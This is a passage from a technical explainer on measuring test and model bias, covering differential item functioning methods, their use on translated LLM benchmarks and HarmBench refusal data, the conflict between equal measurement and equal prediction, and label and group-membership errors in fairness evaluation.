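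| | Group A right | Group B right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | (60 × 60)/(40 × 40) = 2.25 |
| High scorers | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | (90 × 20)/(10 × 80) = 2.25 |

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In both bands they are 2.25 times as high in group A. When the bands disagree, the method combines them into a common odds ratio:

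common odds ratio = sum of (A right × B wrong / n) ÷ sum of (A wrong × B right / n)

where n is the number of people in the band. Here it is (18 + 9)/(8 + 4) = 2.25. The testing industry converts this to its delta scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35, which gives −1.9. The negative sign means that the question is harder for group B than for comparable people in group A.

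Without the matching, one would only have a gap in accuracy, which could come from case mix if one group has more high scorers.

Two bands keep the arithmetic simple but match people only roughly, since low scorers in one group may still be weaker than low scorers in the other. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) used ten bands for school tests in the United States.

Logistic regression uses the total score S itself and needs no bands:

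log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃SG

This is Cleary's regression with a single question in place of the outside outcome. If b₂ differs from zero and b₃ does not, the question has uniform DIF, meaning the disadvantage is the same at every score. In the worked example, b₂ is −0.81, the logarithm of 1/2.25, and b₃ is zero. If b₃ differs from zero, the disadvantage changes with the score.

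The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss this second kind. For example, among 100 low scorers from each group, 60 in group A and 40 in group B might answer a question correctly, while among 100 high scorers from each group, 80 in group A and 90 in group B do. The question favours group A among low scorers and group B among high scorers, but the common odds ratio is only 1.29, or −0.6 on the delta scale, which looks negligible. In the regression, the change in the group difference between the two bands is more than three standard errors from zero.

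Item response models replace the total score with an estimate of the trait. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(T − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with the trait. A question has DIF if a or b differs between the groups. The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets a to 1 for every question. In that model, our question would be 0.81 units harder for group B.

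When an evaluator fits the groups separately, each group's difficulty estimates have their own zero point, so the evaluator has to link the two scales before comparing them. Evaluators usually do this with anchor items, which are questions they assume are equally difficult for both groups.

### How the verdict depends on sample size

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops many American tests, sorts questions into three categories. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, gives the rules:

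- Category A (little or no DIF): the delta value is below 1, ignoring its sign, or not significantly different from zero.
- Category C (large DIF): the value is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1.
- Category B: everything else.

A question's category depends partly on how many people answered it. In the worked example, the delta value of −1.9 has a standard error of 0.56 and is significantly different from zero. But its absolute value is only 1.62 standard errors above 1, just short of the 1.645 that a one-sided test requires, so the question falls into category B. The next table changes the number of people but keeps the percentages the same.

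| People in all | Delta value | 95% interval | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −1.9 | −4.4 to 0.5 | A |
| 400 | −1.9 | −3.0 to −0.8 | B |
| 1,600 | −1.9 | −2.5 to −1.4 | C |

In the smallest sample, a question with apparently severe DIF is classified as negligible (category A). Treating that label as evidence of no DIF repeats the mistake of treating a non-significant accuracy gap as equality, so a category A label from a small sample should be reported with its interval. Even with 400 people, a question whose true DIF value is −1.9 would reach category C only about half the time. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the category C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples.

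The size requirements at least keep a question from being flagged for a trivial difference just because the sample is large. Borsboom, in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, argues that a rule based on significance alone would eventually flag every question in every test, because two groups' difficulties are almost never exactly equal. Maeda and Lu's data covered about 42,000 questions, with an average of more than 1,300 boys and 1,300 girls per question. About 6% of the questions had a value of at least 1 in either direction, and 1.2% had a value of at least 1.5.

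The choice of method also affects which questions are judged to have DIF. Borsboom describes a comparison in which five teams analysed the same answers from English and Spanish speakers to the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning. The teams agreed on only 9 of the 21 questions, judging five to be free of DIF and four to have it. Three of those four were easier for English speakers. The fourth, which asked people to repeat a phrase, was easier for Spanish speakers. The English phrase was "no ifs, ands, or buts", and a literal Spanish translation is much easier to say.

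Across the whole examination, the advantages for the two groups almost cancelled out, so the total score was nearly unbiased. Borsboom warns that removing the four agreed questions could therefore make the total more biased. Cancellation is enough for comparing group averages, but individual patients can still be misdiagnosed.

### Deciding who the test taker is

In school testing, the pupils are the test takers and the exam is the instrument. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements in AI evaluation. In fairness research, the model is the instrument and measures people, but when a developer runs a benchmark, the model is the test taker and the benchmark is the instrument. Differential item functioning (DIF) results mean different things in the two arrangements, so an evaluator has to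 decide which one applies before borrowing a method from school testing.

The course model gives each student only one score, so it has no test questions to compare, but an evaluator can examine its inputs in the same way. Suppose that among students with the same quiz marks and assignment record, those in group A log in to the course website 20 times a month and those in group B log in 12 times. If the difference is about the same at every level of achievement, the login count behaves like a subtest with a lower intercept for group B. This would support the earlier explanation that group B studies offline and identify the input that makes its scores too low. The comparison assumes that quiz marks and assignments reflect effort equally well in both groups.

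The "groups" in a benchmark may be sets of models, or versions of the questions that the same models answer, rather than groups of people. A translated benchmark is still relevant to accuracy gaps between people, because a model that works worse in Swahili will serve Swahili speakers worse. If a model scores 20 points lower in Swahili than in English, it may know Swahili less well, or translation may have made some of the questions harder. More Swahili training data would help with the first problem, and better translations with the second.

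### Translated benchmarks

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for DIF in two benchmarks translated from English. They used answers from 102 language models to MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. They also used answers from 103 models to 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. All the models were open and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

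They fitted a Rasch model separately for each language and, in Global MMLU, for each of six subject areas. As anchors, they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages (63 questions for MGSM). They used these anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, then tested whether each remaining question differed in difficulty between that language and English, controlling the false discovery rate at 5%.

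On average, 48% of the MGSM questions tested had significant DIF relative to English, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. For Global MMLU the average was 32%, but it would be 24% without Swahili, for which the figure was 69%. The figures for Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese were between 21% and 27%. The average shift in difficulty was also large, at 1.1 units for MGSM and 1.5 for Global MMLU, compared with 0.81 in the worked example.

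Dhar and colleagues infer that the instability comes from particular questions rather than from the language as a whole, so retranslating or removing those questions could fix it. Their method cannot rule out an effect of the whole language, because it subtracts any shift the anchor questions share before testing for differences. If poor translation made every Swahili question equally harder, the method would attribute the whole effect to weaker ability in Swahili. The results show that many questions shift relative to the anchors, but not how much of the remaining gap between languages comes from translation.

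The count of flagged questions is probably also too high. The standard errors treat the models as independent test takers, but many open models are variants of one another and share strengths and mistakes. A hundred related models provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the standard errors are probably too small. A question's difficulty could also shift for reasons other than translation. If models had memorised some of the English questions during training, those questions would be unusually easy in English.

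In the DIF analysis, science and mathematics had the highest share of flagged questions (45%) and the humanities had the lowest (24%). Dhar and colleagues still recommend treating science and mathematics questions as more stable, because their difficulty rankings agree better across languages. But rankings can agree well even when many difficulties shift, if the questions differ widely in difficulty to begin with. An evaluator comparing accuracy between languages should care more about the shifts than the rankings, because the shifts change the scores.

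### Refusals in HarmBench

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied sets of models from different developers. They used the results of 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The results came from HELM Safety, a public set of safety evaluations. They counted a response as a pass only if two language-model judges both gave it a perfect score.

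They compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They grouped the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability, then used the Mantel-Haenszel method to test whether models in the same band passed each request equally often regardless of developer. To account for testing hundreds of requests, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without any DIF and flagged a request only if its statistic exceeded the largest statistic from each of 95% of the simulated sets.

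The method flagged 13 requests. When Stewart and colleagues then matched the models separately on direct requests (199), requests embedded in a longer context (99), and requests for copyrighted text (100), only one flag remained. With logistic regression, the number of flags similarly fell from 17 to 2.

Zieky's example of a school test helps explain the drop. If a mathematics test has many algebra questions and few geometry questions, people with equal total scores are well matched on algebra but not on geometry. Geometry questions may then show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them. HarmBench may likewise combine several abilities, since refusing to write malware and not reproducing a song are different tasks. Ability on copyright requests correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with ability on the two other kinds of request. A statistical model with three abilities also predicted held-out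 responses better than the best model with one, reducing the log loss from 0.322 to 0.258.

Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench's single score doesn't measure one attribute. They are more cautious about the DIF results. Matching within each kind of request makes the flags disappear, as one would expect if the single score had mixed several abilities. But the narrower ability estimates come from the same requests that the method then tests, so they can also absorb real differences between the developers. The audit therefore can't rule out such differences.

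The sample is also very small, with 21 models from one developer and 11 from the other. By a rough calculation, a request's odds ratio would have to be around 20 to stand out among 398 comparisons, for example if 95% of one developer's models passed and only 49% of the other's did. Smaller differences would usually go undetected. The matching is coarse, with only three bands, and models from the same developer share training methods, which could produce extra flags.

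The audit's comparison of closed and open models shows why a gap is not DIF. Closed models averaged 0.78 and open models 0.51, but the method flagged no requests because none was detectably harder for the open models than their overall refusal ability would suggest.

### What a test's own scores cannot reveal

All these methods judge each question against the rest of the test, so they have trouble when the rest of the test is biased too. Suppose that every question is 0.81 units harder for group B. In the Rasch model, a person's chance of a right answer depends only on the trait minus the difficulty, and

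T − (b + 0.81) = (T − 0.81) − b

The left side describes a disadvantage that is equal on every question, and the right side describes a group with lower ability. Both predict the same answers, so no amount of data from the test can tell them apart. This may be why the DIF analysis of the Dutch intelligence test found so little. If all the questions in the vocabulary subtest were harder for the minority children, matching the children on their vocabulary totals would have hidden that disadvantage.

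The results can be even more misleading when most questions disadvantage one group. For example, all ten questions on a test might be equally hard for group A, while eight of them are 0.81 units harder for group B. When the evaluator matches people on total score, the eight biased questions have a delta value of about −0.4, which is negligible. The two fair questions have a value of about +1.7, so they appear to favour group B. If the evaluator removed those two, the remaining questions would all be biased against group B, but none of them would show DIF.

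Testing organisations try to reduce this circularity by refining the matching score. ETS runs a preliminary analysis, leaves out questions with high DIF values, and matches people again using the rest. Zwick's review found that refinement improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can reduce it when DIF in the two directions is balanced. Zwick recommends refinement when the pattern is unknown. But refinement works only if the first round leaves out the right questions. In the ten-question example, it would leave out the two fair ones, which would then look even more suspicious in the second round.

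Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, argue more broadly that studies relying only on observed measures cannot, in general, diagnose measurement bias or rule it out. Measurement bias concerns the relationship between a score and an unobserved trait. Researchers usually study the score's relationship with a second observed measure instead, such as the total score in a DIF analysis or job performance in a study of predictive bias. Millsap and Meredith derive the conditions under which one relationship being the same across groups implies that the other is too, and they find these conditions restrictive.

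Matching people on total score can leave a large difference in how two groups answer a question, even when no question is biased. Suppose a test has two questions, each with a difficulty of zero, but the second discriminates twice as sharply (a = 2 instead of 1). These values are the same in both groups, so the test is invariant. Everyone in group A has a trait level of 1, and everyone in group B has a level of 0. Among people who got exactly one question right, it was the second question 73% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B. The gap appears because people with the same total still differ in ability, and the second question is more sensitive to that difference.

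If both questions had the same discrimination, as the Rasch model requires, the shares would be 50% in both groups. In that model, the total score holds all the information the answers contain about a person's ability, so matching on it introduces no error. In other models, the error usually shrinks as the test gets longer and the total becomes more reliable. False alarms of this kind are therefore less of a concern for a long exam than for a benchmark subject with a few dozen questions.

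Estimating the trait with an item response model avoids this error, but the evaluator still has to assume that the anchor questions measure the same thing in each group. Evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the test. For a translated benchmark, people fluent in both languages could check the anchor questions, or the evaluator could compare the results with those on questions originally written in Swahili.

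## Why equal measurement and equal prediction usually conflict

If two groups differ in the trait a test measures, the test will usually make a different share of mistakes in each group, and the same score will usually go with different later outcomes. This is true even when outside evidence shows that the test measures the same thing in both groups.

### Equal measurement, unequal error rates

Suppose a trait T is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and a mean of 0 in group A and −1 in group B. The score is X = T + E, where the noise E is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25 for everyone. People are qualified if T is above 0, and they pass if X is above 0. The test has strict measurement invariance, because a person with trait level t passes with probability Φ(2t) in either group. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z,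 and the 2 comes from dividing t by the noise's standard deviation of 0.5.

Sensitivity is the average of these chances over a group's qualified members. For a group with mean μ, and with φ as the height of the standard bell curve,

sensitivity = ∫₀^∞ φ(t − μ) Φ(2t) dt / Φ(μ)

This gives 0.4262/0.5 = 85.2% in group A and 0.1241/0.1587 = 78.2% in group B. The table shows what happens to 10,000 people from each group.

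| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who pass (sensitivity) | 4,262 of 5,000 (85%) | 1,241 of 1,587 (78%) |
| Unqualified people who fail (specificity) | 4,262 of 5,000 (85%) | 7,799 of 8,413 (93%) |
| People passing who are qualified (precision) | 4,262 of 5,000 (85%) | 1,241 of 1,855 (67%) |
| People failing who are unqualified | 4,262 of 5,000 (85%) | 7,799 of 8,145 (96%) |
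| Right in all | 8,524 (85%) | 9,040 (90%) |

This is the spectrum effect again, because the groups have different shares of borderline people. Among qualified people, 38% in group A and 58% in group B have a trait level below 0.5. About two-thirds of these borderline people pass in either group, compared with about 95% of qualified people above 0.5. Among unqualified people, 38% in group A and 18% in group B are within half a unit of qualifying, so a smaller share of them passes by luck in group B.

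Overall accuracy is higher for group B, even though the test misses more of that group's qualified members. If both groups had a base rate of 50%, their accuracies would be within 0.3 points of each other, but the gaps in sensitivity and specificity would not change.

### The theorem and its correction

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008), prove that this pattern is general. They call a test selection invariant if the first four rates in the table are equal across groups. Their theorem assumes that the trait follows a bell curve in each group, that the average score is a linear function of the trait, and that the noise is normal with the same variance at every trait level. If such a test has measurement invariance and the groups have equal trait variances but different means, sensitivity and precision are higher in the group with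 the higher mean, and the other two rates are higher in the group with the lower mean. Borsboom and colleagues explain the result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which merging subgroups changes a pattern that holds within each of them.

In a simulation of two equally large groups one standard deviation apart, a selector took the top 5% or 25% of the combined pool. Sensitivity consistently differed by 5 to 10 points between the groups, and precision differed by as much as 20 points when the test was less reliable.

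Their theorem for groups with unequal variances contained a mistake, which Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, put right. Two of the inequalities were backwards. The original had also set the qualifying level to zero, which hid its role. The direction of the gaps depends on how far each group's mean lies above the qualifying level, in units of that group's own standard deviation:

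(μ − qualifying level) / σ

If the more varied group has the larger value, it has higher sensitivity and precision. If it has the smaller value, it has higher specificity, and a higher share of the people who fail are unqualified. If the values are equal, all four rates are higher in the more varied group. For example, suppose both groups have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. With the same noise as before, all four rates are 85% in the first group and 92% in the second, whereas under the original theorem, specificity would be higher in the first.

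Heesen and Romeijn also showed that the conflict arises under much weaker assumptions. The trait can have any log-concave distribution (one whose logarithm never curves upward, such as a uniform or an exponential one), provided the groups' distributions differ only by a shift and a stretch. The procedure needn't produce a score, as long as people with more of the trait are more likely to get through. The one small exception is that sensitivity can be equal if the groups have equal variances and the distribution's right tail is exponential, because the qualified members of both groups are spread out in the same way above the qualifying level. Even then, precision differs. Their result goes further than the impossibility results for classifiers, which allow sensitivity and specificity to match when base rates differ.

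An evaluator could easily misread these gaps, because lower sensitivity with higher specificity was also the pattern in case 3, where the course model scored group B too low. The bell-curve calculation from case 3, applied to the table above, would suggest that group B's scores are about a third of a standard deviation too low, even though the test treats people with the same trait level identically.

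Base rates help to separate the two explanations. Under the theorem's assumptions, groups with equal base rates have equal values of (μ − qualifying level)/σ, so one group must do better on all four rates. In case 3 the base rates are equal but sensitivity and specificity differ in opposite directions, so equal measurement can't explain the differences. Equal measurement could in principle explain case 2, where both rates are lower in group B. Group B's members might be more alike in ability than group A's, which puts more of them near the qualifying level. The evaluator would then mistake a narrow spread of ability for scarce training data.

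### Millsap's result

Equal measurement also conflicts with equal prediction. Suppose later performance rises by one unit for each unit of the trait in both groups. The lines that predict performance from the score then both have a slope of 0.8, but group B's line is 0.2 lower because of noise in the score, as in Cleary's test. If group B's trait variance were 0.5 instead of 1, its slope would also fall to 0.67. The lines coincide if the groups have the same trait mean and variance. Otherwise, they generally coincide only if the score contains no noise or the trait has no effect on performance.

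In 1997, Roger Millsap showed that equal measurement and equal prediction generally conflict when a single trait underlies both the score and the outcome. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, explains that if two groups differ in their average trait, a test with no differential prediction must have measurement bias, and a test without measurement bias will generally show differential prediction. Borsboom complains that the profession took little notice. Two years after Millsap's paper, the American testing standards still described equal regression lines as a broadly accepted definition of an unbiased test.

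Both kinds of invariance can hold in part. *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis that Millsap supervised, explains that equal measurement and equal slopes can both hold only if the groups have equal trait variances. Millsap proved in *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) that any remaining difference in intercepts must then favour the group with the higher trait mean.

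Adding a constant to everyone's score in group B shows how the requirements compete.

| Added to group B's scores | Equal measurement? | Sensitivity in group B (85% in A) | Share qualified among people in B scoring exactly 0 (50% in A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.16 | No | 85% | 23% |
| 0 | Yes | 78% | 33% |
| −0.25 | No | 64% | 50% |

Equal sensitivity requires raising group B's scores, while equal prediction requires lowering them. If 0.25 were subtracted from group B's scores, Cleary's test would find no difference between the groups, but the scores would understate the trait by a quarter of a standard deviation for everyone in group B and miss 36% of its qualified members. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a test developer could achieve equal prediction by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group.

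For that reason they argue that "bias" should mean unequal measurement. They add that prediction depends on which outcome one picks and when one records it. Their definition makes sense for an ability test. But the course model is used only to estimate how likely someone is to finish, so calibration seems the more natural requirement for it.

### How overprediction hides bias

Critics of a test often look for underprediction, meaning that a group does better later than its scores suggest. Wicherts and Millsap (2009) put the objection in their title: *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*. The example shows why. Noise alone makes group A's line overpredict for group B by 0.2. If the test also understates everyone in group B by d, people in B have more of the trait than their scores suggest, which offsets the overprediction by 0.8d. Underprediction appears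 only when

d > (1 − reliability)/reliability × difference in trait means

which is 0.25 here. With a bias of 0.1 against group B, the line still overpredicts for that group by 0.12, and an observer who relied on prediction would conclude that the test favours group B.

Real tests show the same combination. The Dutch intelligence test that Wicherts and Dolan reanalysed understated minority children's IQ by about 7 points but had only slight differential prediction. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) examined measurement and prediction together in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, using College Board data on students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. On the SAT's mathematics section, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same level of the ability common to the SAT sections and school grades. Equal measurement was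 rejected at the 1% level in 74.5% of comparisons between Black and White students and 29.9% of those between Hispanic and White students. Yet predictions from SAT scores and school grades are typically too high for Black students.

The estimate assumes that at least one of the other measures is unbiased. Culpepper and colleagues suggest that the bias in the mathematics section may partly explain the differences in prediction. In the simple model above, the bias would have the opposite effect, because a section that understates a group's ability reduces overprediction. Culpepper and colleagues also summarise Millsap's result as if unequal measurement guaranteed equal prediction, which it does not. In the example, a bias of any size other than 0.25 against group B makes both measurement and prediction unequal.

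Reversing the prediction doesn't settle whether a test is biased, because an unbiased test can seem to favour a group in one direction and penalise it in the other. Suppose the performance measure is as noisy as the score. At the same score, people in group B then perform 0.2 worse on average, so the test seems to favour them. At the same performance, their scores are 0.2 lower on average, so it seems to penalise them. Millsap's theorems do provide a check. Under equal measurement, the group with the higher trait mean must have the higher intercept both when scores predict performance and when performance predicts scores. This condition failed in one of his data sets, which had 68,766 examinees.

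A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator has only one score and one outcome. Olivera Aguilar simulated groups whose scores differed by 0.24 to 1.19 standard deviations at the same trait level, and fitted a model that assumed equal measurement. Even with samples of 20,000, the usual test of fit rejected the model only about 5% of the time, which is the test's false alarm rate. The test missed the bias because the model's other estimates had become distorted to fit it. One sign of this was a negative estimate for the variance of the score's noise, which is impossible for a true variance. With samples of 500, this occurred at least 83% of the time when there was bias and less than 5% when there was none.

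Olivera Aguilar proposes treating negative variances as a warning sign. But the model's algebra implies that, sampling error aside, the score's noise variance turns negative only with underprediction, so a bias too small to cause underprediction would not produce this sign. Adding a second test of the same trait made the fit test more powerful.

### How much a more reliable test would help

Noise causes the conflict, so a perfect test would remove it, but the groups' error rates converge slowly as noise falls. This table keeps the two groups unchanged and varies only the noise.

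| Reliability | Difference between prediction lines | Sensitivity, A and B | Gap in sensitivity (points) | Gap in precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 81.5% and 74.3% | 7.3 | 23.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 85.2% and 78.2% | 7.0 | 18.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 89.8% and 83.8% | 6.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 92.8% and 88.0% | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 96.8% and 94.3% | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the difference between the prediction lines but narrows the sensitivity gap by only one point. Halving the sensitivity gap would require a reliability of about 0.98. Because noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of similar questions, the test would have to be about 12 times as long as the one with a reliability of 0.80.

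Published reliability figures can also be too high. Borsboom and colleagues note that SAT scores often have a reliability above 0.90 in the general population, but that applicants to any one college are more alike because people choose where to apply partly by their scores. If the trait's standard deviation among applicants is half as large and the noise is unchanged, a reliability of 0.90 drops to 0.69.

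A suggested remedy that takes less effort is to give anyone who scores near the cut-off extra questions of about that difficulty. This reduces noise where most of the mistakes occur and treats both groups alike. It narrows the gaps in error rates without closing them.

### Reading the two tests together

If the groups differ in the trait and the test is noisy, finding no differential prediction is grounds for suspicion. An unbiased test would overpredict somewhat for the lower-scoring group, so it is more useful to compare the overprediction observed with the amount that noise alone would cause:

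expected overprediction = slope × (1 − reliability)/reliability × gap in average scores

Suppose the slope is 0.8, the reliability is 0.8, the average scores differ by 1.15, and the line overpredicts for group B by 0.08. Noise alone would produce an overprediction of 0.8 × 0.25 × 1.15 = 0.23, which is 0.15 more than the actual figure. The reliability estimate has to come from elsewhere, preferably from a different test of the same trait, because skills that only this test requires count as noise here.

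The missing amount could come from a test that scores everyone in group B 0.15 too low, or from supervisors who rate group B's later performance 0.15 too high. The scores and ratings alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

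## Checking the labels and the sample for bias

Every comparison of predictions with recorded outcomes, from an accuracy gap to Cleary's test, depends on the records being correct. If the records are wrong more often for one group, a good model can look worse than a bad one.

Suppose 160 of the 400 people in a group have the outcome, but the records list 40 of those 160 as not having it.

| | Perfect model | Model that copies the records |
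|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 160 | 120 |
| Accuracy against the records | 360 of 400 (90%) | 400 of 400 (100%) |
| True accuracy | 400 of 400 (100%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| True sensitivity | 160 of 160 (100%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |

The other tests also give misleading results. The perfect model flags 40% of the group, but the recorded base rate is 30%, so its scores appear too high, and recalibrating them would make them worse. A learning curve drawn from these records might show the error falling towards zero as the training set grows, even though the model is learning to miss a quarter of the true cases.

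A model can copy label errors only if they follow a pattern in the inputs, but random errors can still lower its scores. If the records miss a random quarter of the true cases, someone with a true chance of p gets a score of about 0.75p. A person certain to have the outcome scores 0.75 and still passes a threshold of 0.5, but people whose true chance is between 0.5 and 0.67 fall below it.

Label errors may also do more damage than scarcity. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which biased training labels increased the differences between groups considerably more than a shortage of cases from the disadvantaged group did. That is a good reason to check the labels before paying for more data.

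### Labels that stand in for something else

Developers often can't record the outcome that a model's users care about, so they use a substitute. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives the example of COMPAS, whose documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. People who reoffend without getting caught are therefore labeled as not reoffending. If police watch one group more closely, the label's errors will differ between that group and others.

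In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied a program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The program predicts each patient's medical costs for the coming year, without using race. It looked fair when judged by costs. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

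At the score that automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same costs, which explains the difference at that score.

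Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways. They first swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients just above and just below it were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could match that, because the swaps used illnesses from the year the model has to predict. They then trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring 3% when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses.

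This study also shows the value of a second, independent outcome measure. A count of illnesses depends on diagnoses, and people with fewer doctor visits get fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, and found that Black patients were sicker on these measures too than White patients with the same score. But a second measure can't reveal a fault it shares with the first. For example, patients who never see a doctor have neither diagnoses nor laboratory results.

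### Ratings that depend on who is being rated

Psychologists call the outcome a test should predict its criterion. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews 75 years of difficulty in finding good criteria. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a criterion is deficient if it leaves out important parts of the job, and contaminated if irrelevant things affect it, as when a worker's race, gender or appearance influences a supervisor's rating.

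Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, found that how much supervisors liked their subordinates was very strongly associated with the ratings they gave, independent of the workers' ability. This contamination becomes label bias if supervisors tend to like members of one group more.

*Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction* (Rotundo and Sackett, 1999) pointed out that studies of differential prediction had mostly assumed that supervisors' ratings were unbiased. One can test this assumption by checking whether the gap in ratings between two groups of workers depends on which group the supervisor belongs to. A thesis, *Differential Prediction* (2008), used simulations to find when this check has enough power. The most important factors were the number of workers, the size of the bias,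 and the mix of supervisors. The check misses any bias that supervisors of both groups share.

An objective measure of performance avoids relying on a supervisor's ratings. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* used one for 972 employees of a clothing manufacturer. Cognitive ability predicted performance better for Black employees than for White employees, and the study concluded that a single cut-off score for all applicants would underpredict the performance of Black applicants. Most studies of job performance have instead found overprediction. The study covered only one company, and an objective measure can still leave out parts of job performance.

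### Outcomes known only for people already selected

Sometimes the labels are correct but exist for only some people. A bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and a court learns who misbehaves on bail only among those it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. (It goes beyond range restriction, because the selection may depend on things other than the score.)

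Suppose a college admits 9,000 of 10,000 applicants from group A and 240 of 400 from group B, and the course model's predictions are correct for 90% of the students admitted from A and 85% of those admitted from B. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. If the model is wrong about all of them, its accuracy among all applicants is 81% in A and 51% in B. If it is right about all of them, its accuracy is 91% in both groups. It could also be right about the rejected applicants in one group and wrong about those in the other, so the gap could be anything from 40 points in favour of A to 10 points in favour of B.

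To narrow this range, the evaluator has to make an assumption about the missing outcomes, usually that admitted and rejected applicants with the same recorded inputs would do equally well. The evaluator can then reweight the admitted students to resemble all applicants, or predict the missing outcomes with a second model, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does. But the assumption fails if the college also relied on interviews that weren't recorded in the data. The evaluator can't detect that failure from the existing data, but could if the college admitted a few applicants at random.

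Some conclusions need no such assumption. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) consider a yes-or-no outcome and define fairness as equal selection rates, which don't depend on the outcomes. They show that one can sometimes construct a model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

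### Guessed or misrecorded group membership

The group labels can also be wrong. Health researchers in the United States often lack reliable records of race and estimate it from people's surnames and neighbourhoods. Random labelling errors mix the groups and shrink the measured gap, especially when one group is small. If the records wrongly place 4% of group A in group B, 400 people join the 400 who belong there. The model's measured accuracy for B then rises from 85% to 87.5%, which halves the gap.

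Errors in assigning people to groups can instead widen the measured gap if they are related to the model's accuracy. For example, a model might be right about 90% of group A, 80% of the half of group B who live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to B, and 90% of the other half. The true gap is 5 points, but an evaluator who guesses membership from the neighbourhood will find only the first half of group B and report a 10-point gap.

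Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive a formula for this distortion. For a group's error rate it is

distortion = [(1 − m) × e × d₁ − m × (1 − e) × d₂] / s

Here m is the group's measured error rate, e is the error rate for everyone, and s is the group's share of the population. The guessing errors d₁ and d₂ are averages of the guessed probability minus true membership (1 or 0), with d₁ taken over people the model got wrong and d₂ over people it got right. In the neighbourhood example, m is 20%, e is 10.2%, s is 3.8%, d₁ is −0.0189 and d₂ is −0.0193, so the formula gives 5 points, as expected.

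The evaluator can't observe d₁ and d₂, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values and reporting the resulting range of error rates. (Their instructions add the distortion to the measured rate when they should subtract it, but this makes no difference if the range is symmetric around zero.) The reliability of the result depends on the range chosen, and asking a sample of people which group they belong to would help to set that range.

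### How many wrong labels would explain the gap

The evaluator can do a similar sensitivity analysis for the outcomes. If the model is truly right about a share a of the group, and a share e of the test labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If the course model's true accuracy in group B is 90% but its measured accuracy is 85%, e must be 6.25%, or 25 wrong labels among 400. If every wrong label belonged to someone the model got right, 20 would be enough to produce the same drop. So if group A's labels are correct and fewer than 5% of group B's are wrong, label errors can't account for the whole gap.

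Wrong labels can also hide part of the gap. If the model's predictions match 20 wrong labels, which is likely when the training labels have the same fault, the true accuracy in group B is 80% and the true gap is 10 points. With up to 5% of group B's labels wrong, the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 10 points. Such calculations show how much a given rate of label error could change the gap, but they don't estimate the actual rate.

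### Relabelling a sample

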